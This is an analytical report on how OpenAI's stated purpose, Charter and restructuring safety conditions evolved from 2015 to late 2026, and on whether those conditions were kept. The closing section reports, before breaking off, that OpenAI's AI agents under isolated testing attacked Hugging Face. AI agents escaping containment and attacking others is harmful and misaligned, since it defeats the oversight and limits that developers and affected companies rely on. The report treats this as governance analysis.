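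### The clause of December 2015

OpenAI formed its nonprofit in Delaware on 8 December 2015. It attached the original certificate of incorporation to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity registry. Article Third of the certificate gives the nonprofit's "specific purpose" as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence".

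Taken literally, those words describe a grant-maker. However, OpenAI called itself a "scientific research organization" on the registration form. The two descriptions are compatible, because paying its own staff to do research is one way of funding it, and Article Third also allowed any lawful nonprofit activity that furthered the purpose. At the 2026 trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which fits the literal wording better than the laboratory of 2017 does.

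The next sentence begins "The resulting technology will benefit the public". This could be a promise or a prediction, since the certificate mostly uses "shall" to impose duties. The sentence also covers only technology that results from OpenAI's own funding, so it would not have applied to a dangerous AI system built by Google, even though the founders were particularly worried about Google. Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first.

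OpenAI also committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code so that anyone may use and change it. The commitment was weak because OpenAI only had to try, and "when applicable" could excuse almost anything. The board could easily have complied while keeping a model private because it might help someone build a weapon. Keeping a model private to sell access would have been harder to justify, though the board could have argued that the income paid for more research.

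Finally, the nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Article Fifth supports this by requiring that, if the nonprofit closed, any assets left after its debts go to another charity or to a government for public use. Neither article rules out a for-profit subsidiary. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that employees and investors can profit from work that a charity oversees without taking the charity's own assets. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the idea that a charity can control a for-profit company, but it doesn't show how much the charity may let investors earn.

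When OpenAI announced itself to the public on 11 December 2015, three days after filing the certificate, it said it wanted to advance AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This is OpenAI's best-known early promise, but it does not appear in the certificate.

### What OpenAI told the tax authority in 2016

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016 and received it on 3 November. The application was more specific than the certificate. In it, according to TRT World, OpenAI disclaimed commercial products and joint ventures, promised to make its research freely available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis", and called regular sharing "central to the mission". It planned to publish software under open-source licences while keeping ownership of its intellectual property. These plans were compatible, since a copyright owner can let everyone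 use its code, but ownership also left OpenAI free to stop sharing later work.

The research plans included training a program to solve many kinds of games and developing technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language". ChatGPT, a commercial product, has long been able to follow such instructions.

Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable, said the application looked typical. He explained that a charity whose plans change has to report this on its annual tax returns, and OpenAI had done so. The application is good evidence of what OpenAI meant by its purpose in 2016, but abandoning the plans in it wasn't unlawful in itself.

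### The change by April 2020

OpenAI published the AGI wording in its Charter in 2018 and set up the capped-profit company in 2019. The earliest certificate known to contain that wording is an amended one, which Not for Private Gain (2025) dates to 23 April 2020. The California Attorney General's memorandum also shows that the wording predates the deal, because it referred to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified" the day before the closing.

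OpenAI probably didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the change. Under the bylaws attached to the 2017 form, the nonprofit's directors were its only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate.

Others kept citing the old wording after that. Public Citizen (2024) asked Bonta to consider seeking OpenAI's dissolution and quoted a sentence from the registration form as the nonprofit's "express purpose". That sentence described OpenAI's main activity in 2017, and by then the certificate had contained the AGI mission for nearly four years. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), law scholars who examined how OpenAI's structure protected its charitable purposes, also cited the 2015 certificate, but to describe OpenAI's founding.

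OpenAI tends to describe its earlier mission in the new wording. In an April 2025 court filing, it claimed to have had "one mission" since December 2015: to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The following month, it announced that its mission "remains the same". The May statement is right if the comparison starts in 2020. The April claim is wrong about the certificate, although both versions include benefit to the public.

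The amendment also left open whether money donated earlier must still serve the 2015 purpose. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the rule that a charity may use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them, and the early donors gave to an organization that had undertaken to seek open-source release. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), a coalition accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to the capped company in 2019 in exchange for a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. That reasonably answers a claim that the assets were lost, but it doesn't settle whether the stake must still serve the 2015 purpose. Musk's suit might have tested this point, but it failed because it was filed too late.

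The table compares the three stages. The 2020 column relies on the words that *Not for Private Gain* quotes and the words that Wiblin read out on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Element | Certificate of December 2015 | Certificate of April 2020 | After October 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Technology related to AI that the nonprofit funds | AGI | AGI, for both the Foundation and the PBC | Replaced by 2020 |
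| Beneficiaries | "The public" | "All of humanity" | "All of humanity" | Widened by 2020 |
| Openness | Will "seek to open source" technology | No open-source promise in the quoted words | None in the shared mission | Apparently dropped by 2020 |
| Private gain | Barred | Barred | Barred for the Foundation; allowed for the PBC | Kept in the nonprofit |
| Safety | Absent | Absent from the mission; safe development is something the nonprofit "may also" support | Same for the Foundation; the PBC's certificate adds the mission-only rule | Added by 2020 as an option, and in 2025 as a rule for directors |
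| Means | Funding research, development and distribution | "Conducting and/or funding" research, among others | Same for the Foundation; the PBC runs the business | Widened by 2020 |

The most important change is that the present mission covers AGI whoever builds it, while the 2015 clause covered technology that OpenAI funded. That gives the nonprofit a much larger task and more ways of pursuing it. For example, on its tax return for 2024, OpenAI listed support for a study of basic income among its charitable work. Such a study has little to do with funding AI technology, but it fits the present mission more easily because people who lose their jobs to AGI may need another source of income if they are to benefit from the technology.

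The clearest loss is the promise of openness. By 2017 OpenAI had made that promise in the certificate, the tax application, the registration form and the mission line of its tax returns. The tax return for 2020 no longer included it, and no later version of the mission has restored it.

### Did the restructuring delete "safely"?

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission line of its nonprofit's tax return for 2024, released in November 2025. The returns for 2022 and 2023 had given the mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return replaced this with the AGI mission. Many people believe that OpenAI removed the word when it restructured, and Gioino (2026) reported it that way in Fortune, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

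Gioino also wrote that every earlier return included "safely". Her own list shows the word only in those two, although all the returns before 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology". The purpose clause, a separate text, contained the AGI mission before "safely" first appeared on a return. The 2024 return therefore brought OpenAI's description of itself into line with its certificate. Willison (2026) compares the returns year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, and jokes that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns".

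One legal text in the for-profit business did lose a reference to safety. In OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement from the old capped structure, the mission was to ensure that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone, but the PBC's mission omits the word "safe". The PBC instead has the mission-only rule, which is easier to enforce than the word "safe" but covers fewer decisions than the old priority of mission over profit.

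Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who noticed the deletion, has made most of the argument that it matters. He connects it with OpenAI's turn towards investors, the lawsuits over harm to users and a report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He concludes that OpenAI now ranks profits above safety. He adds that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the PBC accountable for safety, because neither organization's mission mentions it. In his view, OpenAI's board has apparently abandoned its safety mission and the attorneys general have let it.

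The tax return is weak evidence for Ebrahim's first conclusion. OpenAI chose to change the line around the time of the deal and could have kept the word "safely", but there is an innocent explanation for copying the certificate's wording. His point about accountability is better and doesn't depend on the return. A board accused of neglecting safety can reply that its mission doesn't mention safety. But Ebrahim also lists the Safety and Security Committee's powers and the mission-only rule among the conditions, and an attorney general could enforce those without the word in the mission.

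OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its tax return, and this deletion deserves more attention. The phrase suited the old structure, but it would misdescribe a business whose directors must now weigh shareholders' returns in most decisions.

OpenAI maintains that its aim is unchanged. Gioino quotes its explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI wrote this about its 2019 rewording of the mission. The explanation dates from December 2024, a year before the tax return changed, so it doesn't explain that change. As Ebrahim acknowledges, OpenAI's website also describes the mission as requiring progress on AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact in the world".

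OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by defining its terms in the PBC's certificate, but it adopted the short mission instead. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed using the certificate to define what makes AGI safe and what it means for AGI to benefit everyone. Those commitments would have been public and hard to change.

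### Is building AGI the purpose or a means?

OpenAI's lawyers began their letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025 by describing the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Later in the letter, they gave the mission of both the nonprofit and the planned PBC as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The later wording requires OpenAI to develop AGI itself, whereas a rival's AGI could fulfill the earlier one.

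Critics hold to the first version. In the April 2025 letter, the campaigners wrote that "building AGI is not its mission" but one way of pursuing it, so any wish to build AGI must give way to the charitable purpose. They quoted Brockman's 2019 statement that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". They also relied on the Charter, in which OpenAI counts the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. But the critics are inconsistent too, since elsewhere in the letter they describe the purpose as "safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity".

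OpenAI's lawyers based their case for attracting investors on the argument that an organisation needs to be at the front of the field to influence how AGI turns out. Among OpenAI's rivals, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with a few companies that have no charitable mission. The lawyers also said that OpenAI's products serve the mission directly, through free access to ChatGPT and partnerships such as Khan Academy's AI tutor.

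This is a good argument that building and selling AI can serve the purpose. The purpose clause lists research as one of the means, so OpenAI is plainly allowed to try to build AGI. But the argument works only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor in the lead. The campaigners doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They also argued that OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in its duty to put humanity first, which the December 2024 plan would have removed to keep OpenAI competitive. The final deal keeps that duty for the Foundation, and for the PBC on safety issues, so the objection is now somewhat weaker.

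A court would begin with the words of the certificate. According to *Not for Private Gain*, Delaware courts follow the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while California courts consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. The mission doesn't specify who builds AGI, which favours the critics under either approach. Brockman's remark and the Charter also favour them. Altman's 2015 message about Google helps OpenAI a little, because it suggests the founders meant to build AGI themselves from the start. But that was their plan for achieving the purpose, and it could change without changing the purpose itself.

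The two readings usually lead to the same decisions. They differ when trying to build AGI first would make a good outcome less likely. Suppose a rival is a year ahead, and its AGI would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI raced to catch up, both companies would cut their testing and the risk would rise to 4%, whoever won. On the critics' reading, the Foundation's directors would need to show that OpenAI winning would do humanity enough good to justify doubling the risk, whereas on the lawyers' second version, standing aside would mean abandoning the mission.

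The recapitalization also changed what would happen to AGI once OpenAI built it. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded them. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and declined to commercialise it, if that was best for humanity. According to Not For Private Gain, the deal removed both safeguards. The Foundation now has approval rights over safety and the power to appoint and remove directors, but no separate right to govern AGI.

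The group sees this as a sign that OpenAI's commercial goals have been "elevated from means to end", but accepts that the old arrangement would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. The loss of these rights supports the critics better than a loose phrase in a lawyers' letter does. The PBC's directors could still refuse to sell AGI because it was unsafe, but they would have to weigh the cost to shareholders if they wanted to give it away to spread its benefits more widely.

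## What force does the 2018 Charter have after the recapitalization?

The Charter has little legal force. The California memorandum obliges OpenAI Group PBC to publish it, but the PBC's certificate of incorporation doesn't contain it. Its best-known promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgement. The Charter had more force before October 2025, because the for-profit company's operating agreement then put it ahead of profit.

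### The four principles

OpenAI's one-page Charter begins with the mission and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers any system that can do this, whether or not it thinks as people do. But "most" is ambiguous. It could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid, so a system that beat people at office work but couldn't fix a pipe might meet the definition by one measure and fail it by another.

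The first principle, "broadly distributed benefits", commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The "long-term safety" principle commits it to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and encouraging other developers to adopt that research. This principle also contains the stop-and-assist commitment.

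The "technical leadership" principle is in tension with this. OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence over AGI's effects on society. Under "cooperative orientation", it promises to work with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 those included publishing most of its research, though OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

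OpenAI doesn't rank these principles, so directors could cite technical leadership to justify speeding up or long-term safety to justify slowing down. The stop-and-assist commitment is the only place where OpenAI specifies what it would do if staying in the lead conflicted with keeping AGI safe.

### The stop-and-assist commitment

In the Charter, OpenAI says it is worried about a late race to AGI that leaves too little time for safety. It therefore commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause reads the same in an archived copy of OpenAI's page from January 2023 as it did on the live page in August 2026, so the recapitalization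 didn't change the wording.

OpenAI offers the trigger only as an example, though people often quote it as a fixed rule. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI at all or building AGI that is safe and beneficial. A rival could easily have a better-than-even chance of the first but not the second.

Suppose in 2027 most forecasters gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival shared its values and took safety seriously, and the Charter defines neither condition. It would also have to decide whether the rival was ahead. If OpenAI put its own chance at 65%, it could conclude that nobody was about to build AGI "before we do". That conclusion is fairly likely because Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal AGI by the end of 2026. Companies in a race tend to believe they can win, so the commitment is least likely to apply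 when the race is close, which is the situation it was meant to prevent.

Even if OpenAI accepted that the trigger had been met, it would need the rival's agreement. A deal in which one leading company stops competing with another could also raise antitrust problems. "Assisting" might mean lending researchers, sharing safety methods or handing over computing power, and these would cost OpenAI's shareholders very different amounts.

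Those costs would matter less if the decision came under the mission-only rule, which bars the PBC's directors from considering shareholders' interests on safety and security issues. There is a good argument that it would, because OpenAI put the commitment under "long-term safety" and justified it by the need for "adequate safety precautions". If the directors treated the decision as commercial strategy, they would have to weigh the mission against the interests of investors who had valued the company at $1.25 trillion. The Charter's wording may therefore be most useful as evidence of which duty applies.

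### What paragraph 4 requires

The only sentence in paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's memorandum states that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, identified by its address on OpenAI's website, and that the Charter "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 3 of the Delaware statement as the matching condition.

Publication is the only action the sentence plainly requires. If the PBC took the page down, Bonta would have a simple claim against the Foundation, which signed the memorandum. But if the PBC kept the page up and ignored the Charter, OpenAI could answer that the rest of the sentence merely describes the Charter.

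Bonta could reasonably reply that one of the "Representations" on which he based his agreement not to object is that the PBC "will use" these principles. If OpenAI never intended the PBC to use them, it gave him false information. If the PBC used them at first and later stopped, he could argue that "will use" was a promise about its future conduct. A court might accept that argument and still find little to enforce, because principles leave a lot of room for judgement and OpenAI worded the stop-and-assist trigger loosely.

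The PBC also has to publish the statement "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," which is inaccurate about its own directors. The statement fits the Foundation's directors fairly well, because they owe duties to the mission and the public. The PBC's directors, however, must weigh shareholders' returns in most decisions. A reader who saw the statement on the company's website could easily think the PBC's directors had a stronger duty to the public than they do.

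### Was the Charter a "key concession"?

A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that the Charter "was important to us" and one of the "key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the remark, agrees that the concession is important but adds that the stop-and-assist commitment doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the PBC's certificate.

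These views are compatible, because the attorneys general were negotiating against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which didn't mention the Charter. The new company could have started without it. A duty to publish the Charter is therefore a gain over that plan, but a large loss compared with the old operating agreement.

The coalition is right that the certificate would be the best place for the commitment. Directors who ignored the commitment there would be violating the company's founding document, and any change to Article III would need the Foundation's approval as long as it held its Class N stock. But the PBC could also have bound itself by signing a contract with the Foundation to follow the Charter, much like the one on the Safety and Security Committee's approval rights. No public text mentions such a contract.

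Investors would probably, and understandably, have resisted putting the commitment in the certificate, since it could one day require the company to abandon its most valuable business. This suggests that they don't see the published version as much of a threat.

Not For Private Gain also values the Charter as evidence of what the mission means. The group wants the Foundation's directors to treat the Charter's principles as a guide, and the attorneys general to use them when assessing OpenAI's compliance. This may be the Charter's most effective remaining role, because a court interpreting a vague mission could look at how OpenAI had explained it.

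### Could OpenAI edit the Charter?

The memorandum has no procedure for changing the Charter. Charter edits aren't among the six PBC actions that need the Foundation's approval. They also aren't among the changes that require 21 days' notice to California, so Attorney General Bonta might learn of an edit from the website.

Whether an edit would break paragraph 4 depends on the words "as published at", which could refer to the text on the page in October 2025 or to whatever text is there at any given time. The neighbouring paragraph on the mission slightly supports the second reading, which favours OpenAI, because it says "as currently codified" and the drafters could have written "as currently published" here. But if OpenAI could put any text it liked at that address, the concession would be worth almost nothing, and Delaware's lawyers clearly thought they had obtained more.

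OpenAI could probably update the Charter's sentence about publishing "most of our AI research" without trouble. Deleting the stop-and-assist commitment would be much riskier, since Bonta could argue that the PBC was no longer publishing the document he had bargained for. OpenAI would be wise to ask him before deleting it. It also has little reason to delete the commitment, because it can easily interpret it in a way that requires nothing.

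### Which commitments have a binding counterpart?

The October 2025 conditions give legal force to most of the Charter's first principle, but to none of the specific promises under the other three.

| Commitment in the Charter | Nearest counterpart in the 2025 texts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all | The mission shared by the Foundation and the PBC | Binding, but very general |
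| Avoid uses that harm humanity | The mission-only rule and the Safety and Security Committee's powers | Binding on safety and security issues |
| Avoid unduly concentrating power | None | Published promise only |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | The Foundation directors' duties to the mission and the public | Binding on the Foundation's directors |
| Minimize conflicts of interest | Conflict-of-interest policies, independent committees and yearly training | Binding, with few details |
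| Do safety research and promote its use | None that requires research | Published promise only |
| Stop competing with a careful rival and assist it | None | Published promise only |
| Stay at the cutting edge | None | Published promise only |
| Cooperate and share research | None | Published promise only |

The Charter's commitment to technical leadership hardly needs a matching legal requirement, because customers and investors already push OpenAI to lead. They don't put the same pressure on it to share safety research or help a rival. Publication alone is least likely to hold OpenAI to those promises when keeping them would cost the company money.

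### The lost profit cap

OpenAI also gave up two promises made outside the Charter, and neither has a counterpart in the new structure. One was the cap on investors' profits, introduced in 2019, which put the principle of broadly distributed benefits into financial terms. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could receive profits of up to 100 times that amount, or $100 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion at the closing, but it had by then invested more than $13 billion, and different caps may have applied to the later investments.

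Investors were pressing OpenAI to remove the cap well before the attorneys general finished their reviews. Mint reported that in late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without caps.

As a simplified example of what the nonprofit exchanged, suppose OpenAI eventually made $10 trillion in profits and the caps limited everyone else to $2 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the caps, while a 26% share would give it $2.6 trillion, ignoring the warrant and any dilution. If profits were only $1 trillion, the others could have taken all of it under the caps, while a 26% share would give the nonprofit $260 billion. OpenAI had presented the cap as a safeguard for outcomes like the $10 trillion one.

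The cap limited investors' profits. Not For Private Gain points out that it also limited how much influence they would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. The Foundation's control over the PBC's board now has to limit that influence.

### AGI and Microsoft's rights

The other lost promise was that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it considerable leverage over Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

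The partners changed those terms on the day of the recapitalization. In matching announcements, OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel sensibly makes a self-interested declaration harder, but the longer licence weakens the nonprofit's old position more, because OpenAI could no longer keep its most important technology from Microsoft simply by establishing that it was AGI.

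A further revision to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in April 2026 removed the disputed clause that would have let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access once OpenAI's systems reached AGI, according to Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI*. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI can now sell through other cloud companies. AGI is still central to OpenAI's mission, but reaching it now seems to have much less effect on its main commercial partnership.

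The revision has mixed consequences for the stop-and-assist commitment. Without exclusivity, OpenAI should find it easier to share its models with another project. But if OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft could presumably keep using the models it had licensed, so OpenAI's technology might still be used in the race after OpenAI had left it.

### The five principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) restated the mission and listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the principles that "guide our work". He didn't mention the Charter, so he didn't repeal it or explain how its principles fit with the new ones.

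Democratization restates part of the Charter. Altman promises to resist the concentration of power, and goes further than the Charter by arguing that AI laboratories shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone. Empowerment and universal prosperity are largely new. They concern giving users freedom, making AI cheap and building a lot of computing infrastructure, which is also OpenAI's business plan.

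The approach to safety also differs. In the Charter, OpenAI worries about running out of time before AGI arrives. Altman puts more emphasis on releasing models in stages, so that society can understand each level of capability and adapt to it. He calls the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to this strategy. He adds that OpenAI must also do technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

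Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI cared less about AGI than before and would "no longer step aside" for a safer project. The first claim has some support, since Altman uses the term AGI twice in the new principles, while the much shorter Charter uses it a dozen times. The second goes too far. The new principles do omit the commitment to step aside, as Desmarais noticed, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website four months later with that commitment intact.

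The closest replacement for the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker because Altman doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop competing. It is also usefully broader, since it could justify a pause when OpenAI is in the lead, while stop-and-assist applies only when somebody else is ahead.

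Under the principle of adaptability, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder fairly read this principle as explicitly reserving the right to change course. But the promise also means that if OpenAI no longer intends to honour stop-and-assist, it should now say so and explain why.

The new list seems to be displacing the old one in practice. In a policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that "five core principles" guided its work but didn't mention the Charter. Seven months earlier, it had told Bonta that the Charter described the principles the PBC would use. The two lists don't openly contradict each other, so OpenAI could hold both. But employees who learn only the newer one won't learn that their company has promised to help a rival under certain conditions. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm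 that it was still committed to that promise and to describe its preparations.

### The November 2026 essay on human control

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company, proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. The Charter contains no such limits. The paper argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

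According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the essay builds on one that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier, calling for shared measures of AI progress. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

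Perplexity gives developers a single number to track as models improve. But scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and count its pieces the same way. A score also doesn't directly show how far a model exceeds people or whether it can hack a hospital, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

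Downes's commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because OpenAI gives no maximum, the limits can rise, and the essay describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Still, a requirement to demonstrate safeguards before going further would be a real limit if somebody other than the developer judged the evidence.

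OpenAI also writes that it would give up on superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future. This adds to the Charter, in which OpenAI assumes that somebody will build AGI and considers only who should build it and how. The statement expresses only intent, though, and the California memorandum doesn't require the PBC to publish or follow it.

The essay and the Charter also offer different solutions to a dangerous race. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing and help the careful leader. In the essay, OpenAI wants many companies to keep competing under common safety standards, and it rejects a race with a "sole winner". A reasonable argument for the newer approach is that combining two leading projects could itself concentrate power, which the Charter commits OpenAI to avoiding. But common standards require several rivals, and perhaps their governments,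 to agree, while OpenAI could begin to honour stop-and-assist by deciding to stop.

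## Were the safety conditions kept in the first year?

OpenAI kept most of the conditions that outsiders can easily check. The Foundation still controls the PBC, the two bodies still share a mission, and a second director now serves only on the Foundation's board. Outsiders know much less about whether OpenAI kept the conditions meant to keep profit out of safety decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, after staff had missed or discounted several warnings. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under consumer-protection and nuisance law, so the case may never settle whether OpenAI broke the conditions.

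### The record, condition by condition

The fullest assessment is a table covering 20 commitments, which Not For Private Gain published in early September 2026. The group rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and one "partially compliant", and couldn't yet rate the other three.

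The group campaigned against the restructuring, and Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the table, now represents the plaintiffs in a separate suit against OpenAI. Still, the table credits OpenAI where the evidence supports it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, is harsher and less careful. Its summary suggests that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams after the restructuring, but its details show that those closures happened over roughly two years, beginning before the deal. It also claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission when it restructured, which confuses the nonprofit's tax return with its certificate.

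| Condition | Coalition's rating, September 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | Compliant | Verified |
| Foundation controls the PBC through Class N stock | Compliant | Verified as of September |
| Foundation and PBC have the same mission | Compliant | Verified as of September |
| PBC publishes the Charter | Compliant | Verified as of September |
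| SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Supported by testimony that it delayed models |
| Foundation directors owe their duties to the mission and the public | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| Foundation holds charitable assets in California | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| Foundation approves six kinds of PBC action | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | Presumed; contract unpublished |
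| SSC's chair is outside the PBC's board but can observe it | Presumed compliant | His place outside the board verified; access presumed |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| Yearly training for directors on both boards | Presumed compliant | Presumed |
| Mission-only rule | Potentially noncompliant | Wording verified; practice in dispute |
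| PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | In dispute |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | In dispute |
| Measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | In dispute |
| Conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Not yet due | Very probably met on 9 September |
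| Yearly public report on the mission | Not yet due | Unclear |

OpenAI's own pages support some of the favourable ratings. For example, in its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which matches the certificate.

A presumption of compliance is much weaker evidence. The regulators would know, but the public wouldn't, if senior staff skipped a meeting with the attorneys general, a training session never took place, or OpenAI quietly amended a contract.

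One of the presumed conditions could soon matter. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, which might include the Foundation's. If the Foundation owns about 22% of the PBC and gave up 5 percentage points, it would lose nearly a quarter of its holding, worth about $62 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, while the other investors would lose nothing. Such a gift would be hard to reconcile with the Foundation's duty to use its assets for the mission.

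The dispute over teenagers is partly about how much the condition requires. The coalition credits OpenAI with several protections, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers launched in August 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and that ChatGPT collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over harm to children and adults, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. The states could win these cases without proving a breach of the memorandum, because it requires OpenAI to keep taking measures but doesn't require those measures to be adequate.

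### Are most of the PBC's directors independent?

Altman is the only manager among the PBC's nine known directors, so on a narrow definition the other eight are independent. Not For Private Gain argues for a broader test and lists commercial ties for six of the nine. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. Vélez and Vince lead Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman holds investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. If all these ties counted against independence, only three of the nine directors would be independent.

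That test is probably too strict to apply in every case. ChatGPT has so many business customers that excluding all their executives would shrink the pool of experienced directors, and a bank that buys AI services may have little stake in OpenAI's profits. The conflict is more serious when a director owns shares in a supplier. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The campaigners call this part of a "pattern of self-dealing". Judging that claim would require knowing whether the three men took part in the decision and whether the terms were fair.

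The memorandum requires policies on conflicts of interest, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its policy. There was also no public confirmation in September that the three independent committees existed. They probably do, since a company preparing to go public needs an audit committee anyway.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack was the hardest test of the safety conditions in their first year. Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The attackers were AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI was supposed to be testing them in isolation.

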